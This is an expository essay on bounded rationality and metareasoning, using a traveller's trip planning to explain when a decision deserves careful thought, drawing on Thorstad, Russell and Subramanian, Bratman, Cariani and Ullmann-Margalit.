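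The usual solution, which Thorstad traces to Herbert Simon, is to call an action rational if a rational procedure produced it. The booking then counts as rational. Some theorists apply the same idea to the regress by finding the best option in the complete hierarchy and counting whatever follows from it as rational.

Thorstad objects that this excuses too much. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. There is evidence that they sense the risk of error, since they take longer and feel less confident than on similar questions without the trap. They may also be managing their thinking well, because overriding every quick answer would take too much effort. Thorstad still wants to be able to call both the wrong answer and the reasoning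 behind it irrational.

The philosopher Jon Elster suggested rejecting premise 3. In his view, the agent at some level stops deliberating and settles for something satisfactory. Thorstad agrees that the agent should stop, but says Elster assumes what he needs to explain. An agent that looks for a satisfactory option still has to set a standard and choose where to look first, and it could deliberate about either.

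Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, by whether the agent took the best option available at that level. Whether the hotel booking is rational depends on how good the room is compared with the others. Whether the choice of procedure is rational depends on the bookings it can be expected to produce and the effort it takes. Choosing the procedure can therefore be rational even when the booking isn't, and because these are separate judgements, this doesn't mean that it is rational to act irrationally.

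This also removes premise 1. A decision to stop thinking is rational if stopping is the best option, even if the agent hasn't weighed it against the others. At the twelfth level, the best option is almost certainly to do nothing. Thorstad suspects that people can't deliberate at more than the first few levels, and that they often manage their thinking by responding to feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, without analysing them.

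I think this is the right answer to Lin's question, but it leaves a practical gap.

An agent that tossed a coin to decide when to stop thinking might happen to stop at the best time, and that stop would meet Thorstad's standard. The traveller also needs a stopping method that she can expect to work on other occasions.

### Optimising the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality applies the standard to the agent's whole program. Let M be the machine, E the range of environments it may meet, with their probabilities, and V(l, M, E) the expected value of what happens when program l runs on M in E. Then

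bounded-optimal program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that can run on M

A program that thinks for too long acts too late, so V already reflects the time it spends thinking at every level. If a further level of weighing wouldn't raise V, the best program doesn't include it. Premise 1 is false on this account, because a rational agent weighs its deliberation only when doing so makes its program better.

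A best program must also exist. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one program must do as well as any other. Finding it is much harder than showing that it exists, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they cannot yet name the best chess program.

They did find the best programs for a simple machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter with one or more recognition procedures, and the slower procedures are more accurate. If the time available is always the same, the machine should run the most accurate procedure that finishes in that time. If each second instead reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount c, it should run the procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the expected quality of the answer and t is the running time.

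When the next letter may arrive at any moment, the best program can be a fixed sequence of procedures, ordered from fast to slow. When the letter arrives, the machine acts on the best answer it has so far. In a simulation with forty procedures, the best sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single procedure at six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The machine never calculates how long to spend on a letter, because the designer has already fixed the order of the procedures.

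The designer doesn't even need to know how the arrival times vary. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. In their simple model, if the program gets a signal when time is up and runs on a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program for whatever pattern the arrivals follow.

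These proofs assume that what the machine does with one letter doesn't affect the next. The traveller's choice of date affects most of her later choices, so the proofs don't cover her case. The general definition covers it, since V depends on everything that happens, but Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider range of programs.

The program's designer still has to choose how much to think about the design, and she can spend too long on it. But she can spread that time over many decisions. If the traveller spends an hour a year improving a rule that she applies to 500 choices, that is about seven seconds per choice. A program's quality also doesn't depend on how anyone found it. Russell and Subramanian show that a designer can get close to the best mail sorter by learning from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one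 with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program is very probably within ε + 2δ of the best. The traveller could likewise learn her rule by trial and error or copy it from a colleague who travels more.

### A fixed rule and the cases it gets wrong

For the traveller, the program is a quick rule for sorting decisions, such as spending half a minute on any choice she can change later for free. She chooses the rule in advance, applies it without reconsidering it each time, and judges it by its results over many trips.

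The obvious objection is that the rule can be plainly wrong in a case she could have recognised. Suppose she has just had a knee operation. She picks a seat in half a minute, as usual, and spends nine hours by the window unable to stretch her leg. She knew about her knee, and with a minute's thought she would have realised that she needed the aisle. Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to moral philosophy's move from judging individual acts to judging general policies, which faces the same objection that it seems perverse to follow a policy when one can see that breaking it would be better.

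Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what it would have taken to see this. Suppose something makes the seat important on one flight in 200, and missing it is as bad for her as losing 100 minutes. Checking before every booking would take her a minute each time and save her an average of half a minute per flight. She does better without the check, even though on one flight it would have saved her 100 minutes. Thorstad makes a similar point about the bat-and-ball problem. An agent could avoid ever trusting a bad quick answer only by overriding every quick answer, so a good way of managing thought will allow some errors.

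The complaint is stronger if her knee already hurts when she opens the seat map. She then notices the problem without searching for it, and she would do better with a rule that allowed for this, perhaps by giving more time to any choice when she already has something unusual in mind. This is a reason to change the rule, but not to weigh every case individually. A nervous flyer worries at every booking, so the exception helps only if her worries are right often enough.

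Sometimes a worry of a kind that is usually groundless will turn out to be correct. If the agent can easily tell it apart from the false alarms, she can change her rule to account for the difference. Otherwise, she could have recognised it only by investigating the false alarms too.

The errors can be much worse than an uncomfortable flight. Thorstad describes a mother who is so occupied with paying for food and electricity that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. He thinks she may have divided her attention rationally and still have been wrong to take the loan. The average used to judge a rule has to include losses like hers at their full size. If the traveller lost 1,000 minutes instead of 100 by missing the problem with the seat, the one-minute check would save her five minutes per flight on average, and she should add it to her rule.

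## Finding the decisions on which many intentions depend

A quick rule for sorting decisions should rank the date of a trip as more important than the seat on the plane. One way to do this is to treat the traveller's plan as a graph, with a point for each decision or intention. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would force her to redo B, unless something else supports B. The seat has no arrows leading out of it, while the date has arrows to the flights, the hotel, the childcare and the meetings, and the flights have an arrow to the train she will take to the airport.

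She needn't draw this graph afresh for every decision, because planning produces most of the arrows anyway and she only has to keep them.

### Where the arrows come from

Many arrows come from the links between ends and means. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes someone planning a family's meals for a weekend. She intends to cook pasta on Saturday, so she intends to go to the grocery store for the ingredients. If she decides to order a takeaway instead, she no longer needs to shop for Saturday. In another example, a person has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. Choosing that show would mean cancelling the reservations and selling the tickets. Cariani distinguishes reconsideration from revision, which repairs the rest of the plan after a change. The graph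 helps to estimate how much revision a change would require.

Arrows can also run from means to ends. Many planning programs store causal links, which record that one step makes true a condition that a later step needs. Catching the morning flight, for example, puts the traveller in the right city for her afternoon meeting. Two steps can therefore have arrows running in both directions between them. If she drops the meeting, the flight has no purpose, and if she moves the flight to the evening, she misses the meeting.

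Drawing an arrow from every step to the next one in time would be a mistake, because some steps can be done in either order. Muise, McIlraith and Beck studied partial-order plans, which leave the order of such steps open. They reasoned backwards from the goal to find the conditions under which such a plan can still succeed. An agent that knows these conditions can switch to a different order when something unexpected happens, without redoing the plan. If the hotel's website is down, for example, the traveller can arrange the childcare first.

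A third source is the reasons an agent records for what it believes or intends. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) was a program that stored justifications for its beliefs. In the simplest case, a justification is a list of other beliefs that together support the belief. A belief can have several justifications, and the program keeps it as long as one of them still holds. When the program drops a belief, it finds the beliefs that relied on it and looks for other justifications for them. The same method works for intentions, and it distinguishes an intention that needs both A and B from one that either A or B would support, which plain arrows don't show.

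### Measuring what rests on a decision

Suppose the traveller will give a talk on her trip and has promised to give the same talk at a seminar at home on 1 May. Her plan is below, with invented costs in the units she uses to compare trips.

| Intention | What supports it | Cost of redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the flights | Date and passport | 400 |
| Stay at the hotel | Date and passport | 200 |
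| Meet four colleagues | Date and passport | 150 |
| Use the childcare | Date and passport | 100 |
| Take the train to the airport | Flights | 50 |
| Keep the last week of April free to write the talk | Date and passport, or the seminar | 250 |
| Swap classes with a colleague that week | The free week in April | 50 |

The simplest measure counts the intentions she can reach by following arrows from the date. This gives seven, which is too many. If she moved the trip to June, she would still need the talk for the seminar, so she would keep the week in April and the class swap. A better measure counts only the intentions she would drop if the date changed, which gives five.

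One might look for these five by checking which intentions have no path to them except through the date. That works when every arrow is an alternative support, but here it goes wrong. A path leads from the passport to the flights without passing through the date, yet a valid passport won't save a booking for the wrong week. The traveller should instead remove the date and see what falls:

1. Remove the decision.
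2. Remove each intention that has no complete justification left.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing else falls.

This takes very little computation even for a plan with thousands of intentions, because the program needs to check a justification only when it loses one of its members. Circular reasons need care. Suppose the traveller chose a hotel and a restaurant because both were near her colleagues' office, and later noted that each was also convenient for the other. If the office moves, the two choices still seem to justify each other. Doyle's system ruled out such circular support. An agent can do the same by starting from the facts and decisions that still stand and adding back only the intentions they support.

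Counting intentions also ignores how much each would cost to redo. If the traveller picks a restaurant for dinner with ten people, ten arrangements may depend on her choice, twice as many as depend on the date. But changing each one takes a message that costs her perhaps 1 unit, so changing all ten would cost about 10, while changing the date would cost 900.

Some of these costs are uncertain, so the most useful measure is the expected cost of redoing:

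expected redoing cost = Σ qᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of redoing the i-th intention, and qᵢ is the chance that she would have to redo it if the decision changed. If there is a 10% chance that the seminar will be off by then, the two April intentions add 30 units. If there is a 50% chance that the hotel will let her change her booking for free, she can subtract 100. The examples below assume that the seminar will happen and the hotel won't allow changes, so the figure stays at 900.

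### Which of these decisions deserve thought

Suppose the traveller's default date has a 20% chance of being wrong. Thinking about it would cost her 20 units and reduce the chance to 5%. If a wrong date means redoing 900 units' worth of arrangements, then

gain from thinking = (0.20 − 0.05) × 900 = 135

After she subtracts the 20 units, thinking about the date is worth 115 units. This figure is the value of computation, with the loss from a wrong choice read from the graph.

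| Decision | Loss if she gets it wrong | Chance of a mistake, before and after thinking | Gain from thinking | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 900 | 20%, then 5% | 135 | 115 |
| Seat | 15 | 20%, then 5% | 2.25 | −17.75 |
| Renewing the passport | 900 | 0%, then 0% | 0 | −20 |

Thinking is equally likely to correct a mistake about the seat, but the correction is worth too little. Given these chances and the effort involved, thinking is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose her more than about 133 units. Near that threshold, counting the wrong intentions can change whether thinking seems worthwhile. If a decision supports 100 units' worth of intentions by itself and another 100 that something else would keep in place, the simple count gives a gain of 30, but the real gain is 15, which is too little to justify the effort.

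The passport scores the same as the date on every measure of the graph, because it supports all seven intentions and the same five would fail without it. But the traveller's only sensible option is to renew it, so deliberation can't improve her choice. She needs a reminder to send off the form. An agent that deliberated carefully about every heavily connected point in its plan would waste a lot of time on steps like this one.

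The graph can also overstate the stakes of a real choice. The 900 units are what the traveller would pay to correct a wrong date, but she could also keep the date and put up with it. She would do whichever is cheaper, so

loss from a wrong choice = the smaller of (cost of redoing, cost of living with it)

If the date clashed with her daughter's exams, she might pay 900 to move the trip. If it only meant missing a colleague's party, which she values at 100, she would take the trip anyway. The gain from thinking would then be 15, and she should accept her default date.

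Existing plans can also make new options more or less attractive. *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001), by John Horty and Martha Pollack, builds on Bratman's account of intentions. Horty and Pollack evaluate an option against the plans the agent already has, rather than in isolation as standard decision theory does. One way to measure the option's cost is to subtract the cost of the existing plan from the cost of the combined plan. A visit to a second city might cost a traveller 250 units as a separate trip but only 60 if she is already flying to the country. A week in June might be 50 units better than a week in May before she has booked anything, but 850 units worse once she has booked May. Those bookings then count against reopening the choice, so she should think it through before making them.

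### Decisions whose results the agent will use often

The date is a choice the traveller makes once. Other choices come up repeatedly, and a better answer then pays off each time. The neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out how an agent should take this into account when it decides what to think about next. As *Exploring replay* explains, they considered an agent that updates its estimates of how good each action is in each state. What matters about an update is whether it changes what the agent would do there. Its priority is

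priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the agent expects on each visit to the state because its choice there has improved. Need is the number of times it expects to visit the state, with earlier visits counting for more. In symbols,

gain = Σₐ (π_new(a) − π_old(a)) q(a)

need = Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in that state t steps from now)

where π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the chances of choosing action a before and after the update, q(a) is the value of that action after the update, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later visits.

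Renewing the passport has zero gain, because thinking can't change that choice, so its priority is zero however often the traveller uses the passport.

The choice of seat can be worth thinking about if she will need the answer repeatedly. A better seat gains her 2.25 units on a single flight. If she works out once which seats suit her and applies the answer to her next forty flights, she gains 90 units, ignoring the lower weight of later flights, which is more than enough to justify 20 units of thought. She could not have learned this from the graph, because no other intention depends on any of the forty seats.

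A similar trade-off arises when an agent chooses what to remember. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues that, for programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, the value of storing something depends on how often the program will look it up and on the consequences of an error. If mistakes about one fact become more serious, that fact may become the one worth storing, even if the program looks up each fact as often as before. The paper adds that estimating these values also takes resources.

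Gain is hard to estimate because the agent must predict whether thinking will change its mind. It may learn to do this from experience. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* describes an artificial neural network that learned when to plan, without first having to work out a plan to see if it would be useful. The traveller could likewise learn which kinds of choice she tends to change after thinking, but only for kinds she faces often.

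Mattar and Daw were trying to explain replay, in which the brain reactivates patterns of activity from earlier experiences. In rats, for example, cells that represent places along a route can fire in sequence while the animal stands still. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found some support for a link with planning in humans. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more beneficial. But after learning the result, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often, which looks more like preserving memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* explains existing findings through principles of memory, without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour. It is therefore unclear how far brains set priorities by gain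 and need, so the case for an artificial agent doing so rests on the mathematics.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards which actions to take, have a related idea called a critical state. This is a state in which the choice of action makes a large difference. One measure is the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all the available actions:

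spread = maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows from it. If three possible weeks are worth 1,000, 990 and 980 units, the spread is 10. If they are worth 1,000, 400 and 100, it is 500.

Because Q includes later consequences, an agent that knows these values can find important decisions without drawing a graph. But programs usually learn them from many attempts, and the traveller will take this trip once. The spread also measures how much a bad choice would lose, not how much thinking would help. Whether to renew the passport has an enormous spread because not renewing it is so bad, yet the choice is obvious. And until the traveller checks the school calendar, all three weeks may look equally good to her. The spread of her estimates is then close to zero, although this is when she most needs to think. An agent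 that uses the spread should also consider how uncertain its estimates are.

### Decisions the agent cannot undo

A decision can have high stakes even if no other intention depends on it. If a mistake can't be corrected, the loss is all the harm that comes from living with the mistake. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a case like this, in which developing a natural area would destroy it permanently. They showed that an owner who expects to learn more later has an extra reason to wait, because developing now gives up the chance to use what she learns.

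Suppose a valley's owner can build on it now for a profit of 60 units, or a year later for a profit of 55. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 100 units or nothing, and a survey will settle which by next year. If she had to choose now and for ever, she should build, since 60 is more than the valley's average value of 50. If she waits, she can keep the valley when it turns out to be worth 100 and build when it doesn't, which gives

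0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55 = 77.5

Waiting is therefore better by 17.5 units. Part of its value is option value, the value of still being able to choose after the survey. If she could remove the buildings for free and restore the valley perfectly, she would have no reason to wait, because she could build now and change her mind later.

Thinking can serve the same purpose as the survey. In *Thinking Ahead*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) modelled a person who can think about future decisions before they arise, though this delays what she does now. They point out that thinking about later decisions can improve the current choice only if that choice is at least partly irreversible. The traveller can book a refundable ticket today and think about the rest of the trip tomorrow, but she should do more of that thinking before booking a non-refundable one.

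Their model also gives a reason to think ahead even when the current choice is obvious. An investor pays to set up a project, waits to see which circumstances arise and then picks a safe or a risky way to run it. Investing is worthwhile even if she always plays safe, so further thought can't change her decision to invest. But if she invests before thinking about how to run the project, her money lies idle while she thinks.

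A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. The project costs 100 units, and both thinking and waiting for the circumstances take one period. Each period of delay reduces the present value of a cost or a return by 10%. A guess about how to run the project returns 115 on average, and a well-considered choice returns 120.

| What the investor does | Present value |
|---|---|
| Invests now and guesses later | 0.9 × 115 − 100 = 3.5 |
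| Invests now and thinks later | 0.81 × 120 − 100 = −2.8 |
| Thinks now and invests afterwards | 0.81 × 120 − 0.9 × 100 = 7.2 |

Whether an action is irreversible can depend on the deadline. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long call an action "essentially irreversible" if the agent can't reverse it in time to achieve its goal. If the traveller posts her passport to a consulate ten days before her flight, she can get it back, but perhaps not before the flight. A useful check before acting is to compare the time needed to undo the action with the time left.

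### Intentions that do not exist yet, and other people's plans

When the traveller chooses her date, she hasn't booked anything, so no arrows lead out of the date in her graph and it looks as unimportant as the seat. By the time she can see from her bookings that the date matters, the best time to think about it has passed.

The traveller can partly remedy this by using plans she has made before. The agent design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack includes a plan library, which Cariani describes as a background catalogue of the plans the agent knows about. Her usual plan for a trip abroad includes flights, a hotel and childcare, so she can estimate the likely cost of changing the date before she books them. If changing the date would have cost her 700, 800, 1,000 and 1,100 units on her last four trips, the average of 900 is a reasonable estimate for this one.

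She should also consider when she would discover a mistake. If there is a 50% chance that the school will send out the exam timetable before she books anything, the expected redoing cost falls to 450 and the gain from thinking falls to 67.5, still well above 20.

Past plans help less with a decision of a new kind, such as a first move abroad. She can then imagine she has already chosen and list the next few things she would do. The list needn't be complete. In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, a person facing a great many future decisions does best to act on a guess and think about each one when it arises. With fewer, the person does best to think about a few of them first and go ahead if the results are good enough.

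The traveller's graph also leaves out other people's plans. One of the four colleagues may be taking a train from another city, and another may have moved a class. The graph includes the 150 units the traveller would lose by rearranging the meetings, but not what her colleagues would lose. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) builds on SharedPlans, a formal model of planning together whose original version did not require one agent to intend another's actions. Likewise, the traveller need not intend her colleague's train journey, so a graph of only her own intentions will leave it out.

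She can ask each colleague what they would have to change if the date moved, and add a rough estimate of their loss to her total. If two of them would each lose 100 units, and she cares about their losses as much as her own, the total rises from 900 to 1,100 and the gain from thinking rises to 165. She can also tell them the date is provisional until she has checked it, so they don't plan around it too early. Neither step covers the people who rely on her colleagues, and she may never have met those people.

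### Big decisions and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that ordinary decision theory covers only medium-sized decisions. *Big Decisions* (2006) compares it to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. The smallest decisions are choices between options the agent has no reason to rank. An Oxford University Press (2021) blog post on her work gives the example of taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes from a shelf. Deliberating would be senseless, so the shopper just picks one.

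At the other end are decisions that change the person who makes them. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives such a decision four marks:

- It is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values.
- It is irrevocable, or reversing it would be prohibitively costly.
- The person knows both of these things and believes that she has a real choice.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may later judge her life by comparison with it.

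Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved. She had heard of evidence that people take less care over big decisions like this than over ordinary ones, but she didn't know whether it was right.

It is hard to say how large a mistake in one of these decisions would be. *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring and was happy, so he had lost something by his old values but not by his new ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that such cases seriously challenge decision theory, because the theory can't hold the person's values constant. The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees, arguing in *Transformative Choices* that standard approaches can handle cases where an event that follows from a choice transforms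 someone. Their disagreement is about how to compare the options, and an agent doesn't have to resolve it to recognise that a decision would reshape most of its later plans.

Recognition fails when someone makes a large decision without noticing. Ullmann-Margalit calls the change converting if the person doesn't believe that she has a real choice, and drifting if she takes a series of small steps without realising that they add up to a big decision. The traveller might drift by agreeing to a second visit, then a third, then renting a room near her colleagues and taking on a student there. After three years she has in effect moved her career abroad without ever sitting down to consider it.

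The test used for the date and the seat would miss this. Suppose she takes forty such steps and each would require 15 units to reverse. Thinking about any one of them gains 2.25 units, as it did for the seat, so she never has reason to spend 20 units doing so. Reversing all forty would require 600 units. If thinking about the whole move reduced the chance of a mistake by the same 15 percentage points, it would gain 90 units.

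A partial remedy is to keep a running total for steps that lead in the same direction. When the total passes 133 units, the point at which deliberation becomes worthwhile, the traveller should flag the direction as a decision of its own. If each step is 15 units, she would flag it at the ninth step. It is hard to see that the steps belong together, since renting a room and taking on a student don't look like parts of one choice. A review at fixed intervals relies less on noticing the pattern. Twice a year, she could ask whether she would choose her present arrangements if someone offered them to her all at once.

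Groups can drift too. The economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway, the only reliable way in and out of the town in bad weather. Travellers often took the plane or the bus in good weather, so the railway no longer earned enough to cover its costs. They had each chosen how to make one journey without ever choosing whether the town should have a railway. A running total kept by one traveller would not have helped, because her own journeys made almost no difference.

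Small steps can also be a sensible way to approach a big decision. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes a strategy called testing the waters, in which people take small, reversible steps when a decision would be hard to reverse. The traveller could spend a month working abroad before deciding whether to move. To avoid drifting into the move, she can choose in advance what she wants to find out and when she will decide, and keep her flat at home until then.

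## Setting a cheap trigger for careful thought

The traveller can now estimate how much depends on a decision and how hard it would be to undo, but she can't do this for all forty choices on a trip. She needs a trigger she can check in a second or two, using what she already knows.

Bratman and colleagues included a test of this kind in their design for an artificial agent. The test picks out the few new options that the agent should consider even though they conflict with its plans.

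### A filter with an override

An option goes through up to four steps:

1. The agent proposes it. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in a partial plan, such as visiting a library or a bookshop to get a book she intends to read. An opportunity analyser proposes options when she notices a change in her surroundings.
2. A compatibility filter compares the option with her existing plans. If it fits them, it goes on to deliberation.
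3. If it clashes with them, it normally goes no further. But a filter override also checks each option against a list of conditions. A clashing option that meets one of them goes on to deliberation too, along with the intention it clashes with.
4. The agent weighs the remaining options against one another and adds the result to her plans as a new intention.

Suppose the traveller has settled on the second week of May for her trip when she receives two invitations for that week, one to a neighbour's barbecue and one to an interview for a job she has wanted for years. She declines the barbecue without reconsidering her plans. The interview meets one of her conditions, perhaps that it could affect her career, so she thinks about the date again. She may still keep the date, since the override only prompts her to consider the interview.

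The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only for clashes that are easy to detect, such as overlapping times. They accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that clash, or "clogged", blocking some that don't. If the traveller compares only dates, she may turn down a video call she could have taken from her hotel.

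### When caution pays and when boldness does

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a clashing option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Sent to fix a faulty display, she assumes the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one, but finds something unexpected when she arrives. They describe six versions of what happens next.

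| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | She turns it up, which is far cheaper than fitting a new tube | Caution pays |
| She could repair the old tube | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but working this out takes more time than it is worth | Caution doesn't pay |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would probably fail again soon | Yes | She fits the new tube as planned, after losing time | Caution doesn't pay |
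| A spare tube that is worse than hers | No | She fits her own, as she would have done anyway | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare that is easy to compare with hers | No | She misses an improvement that would have taken little thought | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would keep her from important work | No | She fits a slightly worse tube and gets on with the work | Boldness pays |

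In the last case, Rosie does something she would have rejected if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues don't count this against her design, because thinking and then switching would have left her worse off overall.

They argue that no design can always avoid the three unfavourable cases. If tubes are expensive, Rosie may do well to reconsider whenever she sees an alternative to fitting a new one, although she will sometimes waste time on a tube that isn't worth repairing. With a stricter override, she would waste less time but miss more real savings. If the tubes are all much alike, she may do better to ignore spares, although she will sometimes pass over a better one. Loosening the override to catch those would make her waste more time on spares that aren't better.

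They add in a footnote that if an agent deliberated only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, she could skip the deliberation and take the new option whenever the override fired. This argument works for Rosie, who has one plan and one alternative, but less well for a choice among several options. Even if a trigger detected with perfect accuracy that the traveller's default week was wrong, she would still have to work out which other week to choose. The trade-off between the two kinds of error is the stronger argument, because it applies to any test that relies on rough signs.

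### Comparing options on a single known feature

Bratman and colleagues didn't specify which conditions the override should contain. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested the Bratman group's strategy in a simulated world where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. As Cariani describes it, their agent reconsiders when a new hole's value exceeds its current target's by more than a fixed number of points. Pollack's later simulations, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, confirmed that filtering out clashing options can improve an agent's score.

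Cariani wants a rule that would also work outside Tileworld, and objects to four other approaches:

- Comparing points is too specific to one task. Suppose an agent has to reach 100 points as soon as possible, has 97 and is heading for a distant hole worth 10. A nearby hole worth 3 would let it finish sooner, but the rule ignores that hole because it is worth fewer points.
- Some agents reconsider after a fixed number of steps. But whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed, and the passage of time is only a rough guide to that.
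- Cariani also considers a broader version of the points rule, in which the agent compares how desirable the two options are overall. This would deal with the nearby hole, but working out overall desirability is most of what deliberation consists of, so the trigger would take almost as much effort as the thinking it was meant to ration.
- An agent could estimate the value of deliberating and compare it with the value of carrying on, as Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, propose. Cariani examines a later Tileworld program from the same line of research. It estimates the value of deliberating from the number of new holes and the agent's average distance from places on the grid, and so ignores what the holes are worth. He also doubts that such a rough check of the surroundings counts as reasoning about reasoning.

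A rough check can be a good trigger whether or not it is really metareasoning. But Schut and Wooldridge's agent has to know in advance how its environment tends to change, which they admit may be very demanding.

Cariani's own proposal is to compare options one feature at a time, using only features that the agent knows at almost no cost. He calls these known determinants of desirability. Let dᵢ be how well an option does on feature i, and τᵢ the threshold for that feature. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one feature,

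dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Each feature has its own threshold because one euro, one hour and one colleague don't matter equally. Suppose the traveller's thresholds are €150 for the fare and one for the number of colleagues she can meet. She hears of another week when flights are €90 cheaper and two more colleagues are free. She reconsiders because the difference in colleagues exceeds its threshold, even though the difference in fare doesn't. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only feature.

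The rule can fire for a bad option, such as a fare that is €200 lower because the journey takes thirty hours, but deliberation will soon correct that. It can also miss a week that is €100 cheaper, suits one more colleague and has a better hotel, because none of these advantages is large enough alone to trigger it. Cariani responds to a similar case in Tileworld by describing the agent's features more richly, so that progress towards a target score also counts as a feature. But each added feature can cause more false alarms. If ten unrelated features each set off the trigger for 2% of unimportant options, together they will do so for about 18%.

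The rule also misses cases where the decisive feature takes effort to find out. Cariani describes a version of Tileworld in which the agent can't see what a hole is worth until it gets close. The high value of a distant hole then can't trigger careful thought. His everyday example is choosing between a public and a private school, where the value of each option depends on a complicated mix of facts and attitudes. He accepts these misses because an agent that investigated complicated matters just to decide whether to deliberate would lose much of the benefit of having settled plans.

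The traveller can avoid some of them without investigating anything. She may not know when her daughter's exams are, but she knows immediately that she hasn't checked. She can treat the unchecked calendar as a feature in its own right and flag the date because of it. It is still unclear whether a rule like this does better in practice. Cariani doesn't test his account, but calls for simulations that compare it with the alternatives.

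### Flagging a decision the agent has not yet made

Neither design would direct more of the traveller's thought to first choosing a date than to choosing a seat. Both are for reopening old plans, and when she first chooses a date she has no old plan to reopen. In Bratman and colleagues' design, options that fit her existing plans go straight to deliberation, so competing weeks and competing seats are treated the same way. Cariani's rule compares an option with the agent's current answer to the same question. If there is no current answer, the option stays filtered out, and Cariani leaves new questions to the agent's ordinary deliberation.

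The trigger needs three changes to do that. The traveller has to apply it to every decision she is about to settle, including those that clash with nothing. Her default choice has to take the place of the existing intention in the comparison. And the test has to cover dependents and reversibility as well as rival options, because she may not have a rival in mind. She could ask three questions in order:

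1. Could there be more than one sensible option? If not, she goes ahead.
2. Would a mistake be costly both to undo and to live with? If so, she flags the decision.
3. Is another option much better than the default on some feature she already knows? If so, she flags the decision.

| Decision | More than one sensible option? | Mistake costly to undo and to live with? | Rival much better on a known feature? | Flag? |
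|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing the passport | No | – | – | No |
| Date | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Seat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seat, when her knee already hurts | Yes | No | Yes, the aisle has room for her leg | Yes |

The first question is whether other options exist, including ones she hasn't thought of. The date can feel like a choice with one option because she has thought of only one week.

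For the second question, she can sort decisions by kind instead of tracing what depends on each one. She knows from past trips that moving one usually costs about 900 units, so she can put the dates of trips abroad on a short list of things to flag. Some signs of irreversibility also take no extra effort to spot, such as the words "non-refundable" on a payment page. Norman and Long gave their agent simple background processes that check for dangers to its goals, including actions it couldn't reverse in time.

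Irreversibility alone shouldn't trigger careful thought, because the traveller would then flag every meal. Once she has drunk a cup of tea, she can't undo it, but she can easily live with not having had coffee.

### How likely a decision must be to need thought

None of these signs is certain, so the agent has to decide how strong the evidence must be before she flags a decision. Suppose that careful thought gains her 100 units, after its cost, when a decision needs it and loses her 5 when it doesn't. If p is the chance that the decision needs it, she should flag the decision when

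100p − 5(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is more than 5/105, or about 4.8%. In other words, thinking always uses up 5 units and sometimes gains 105, so it is worthwhile when the chance of the gain exceeds the cost divided by the gain.

Now suppose she faces 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are important in the sense that they need careful thought. Her trigger flags 90% of the important ones and 10% of the rest, which makes 18 hits and 98 false alarms. Compare this with thinking hard about everything:

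with the trigger: 18 × 100 − 98 × 5 = 1,310

thinking about all of them: 20 × 100 − 980 × 5 = −2,900

The trigger itself takes effort. At half a unit per decision, it uses 500 units, leaving a gain of 810. If it took more than 1.31 units per decision, she would do better to drop it and make every decision without careful thought.

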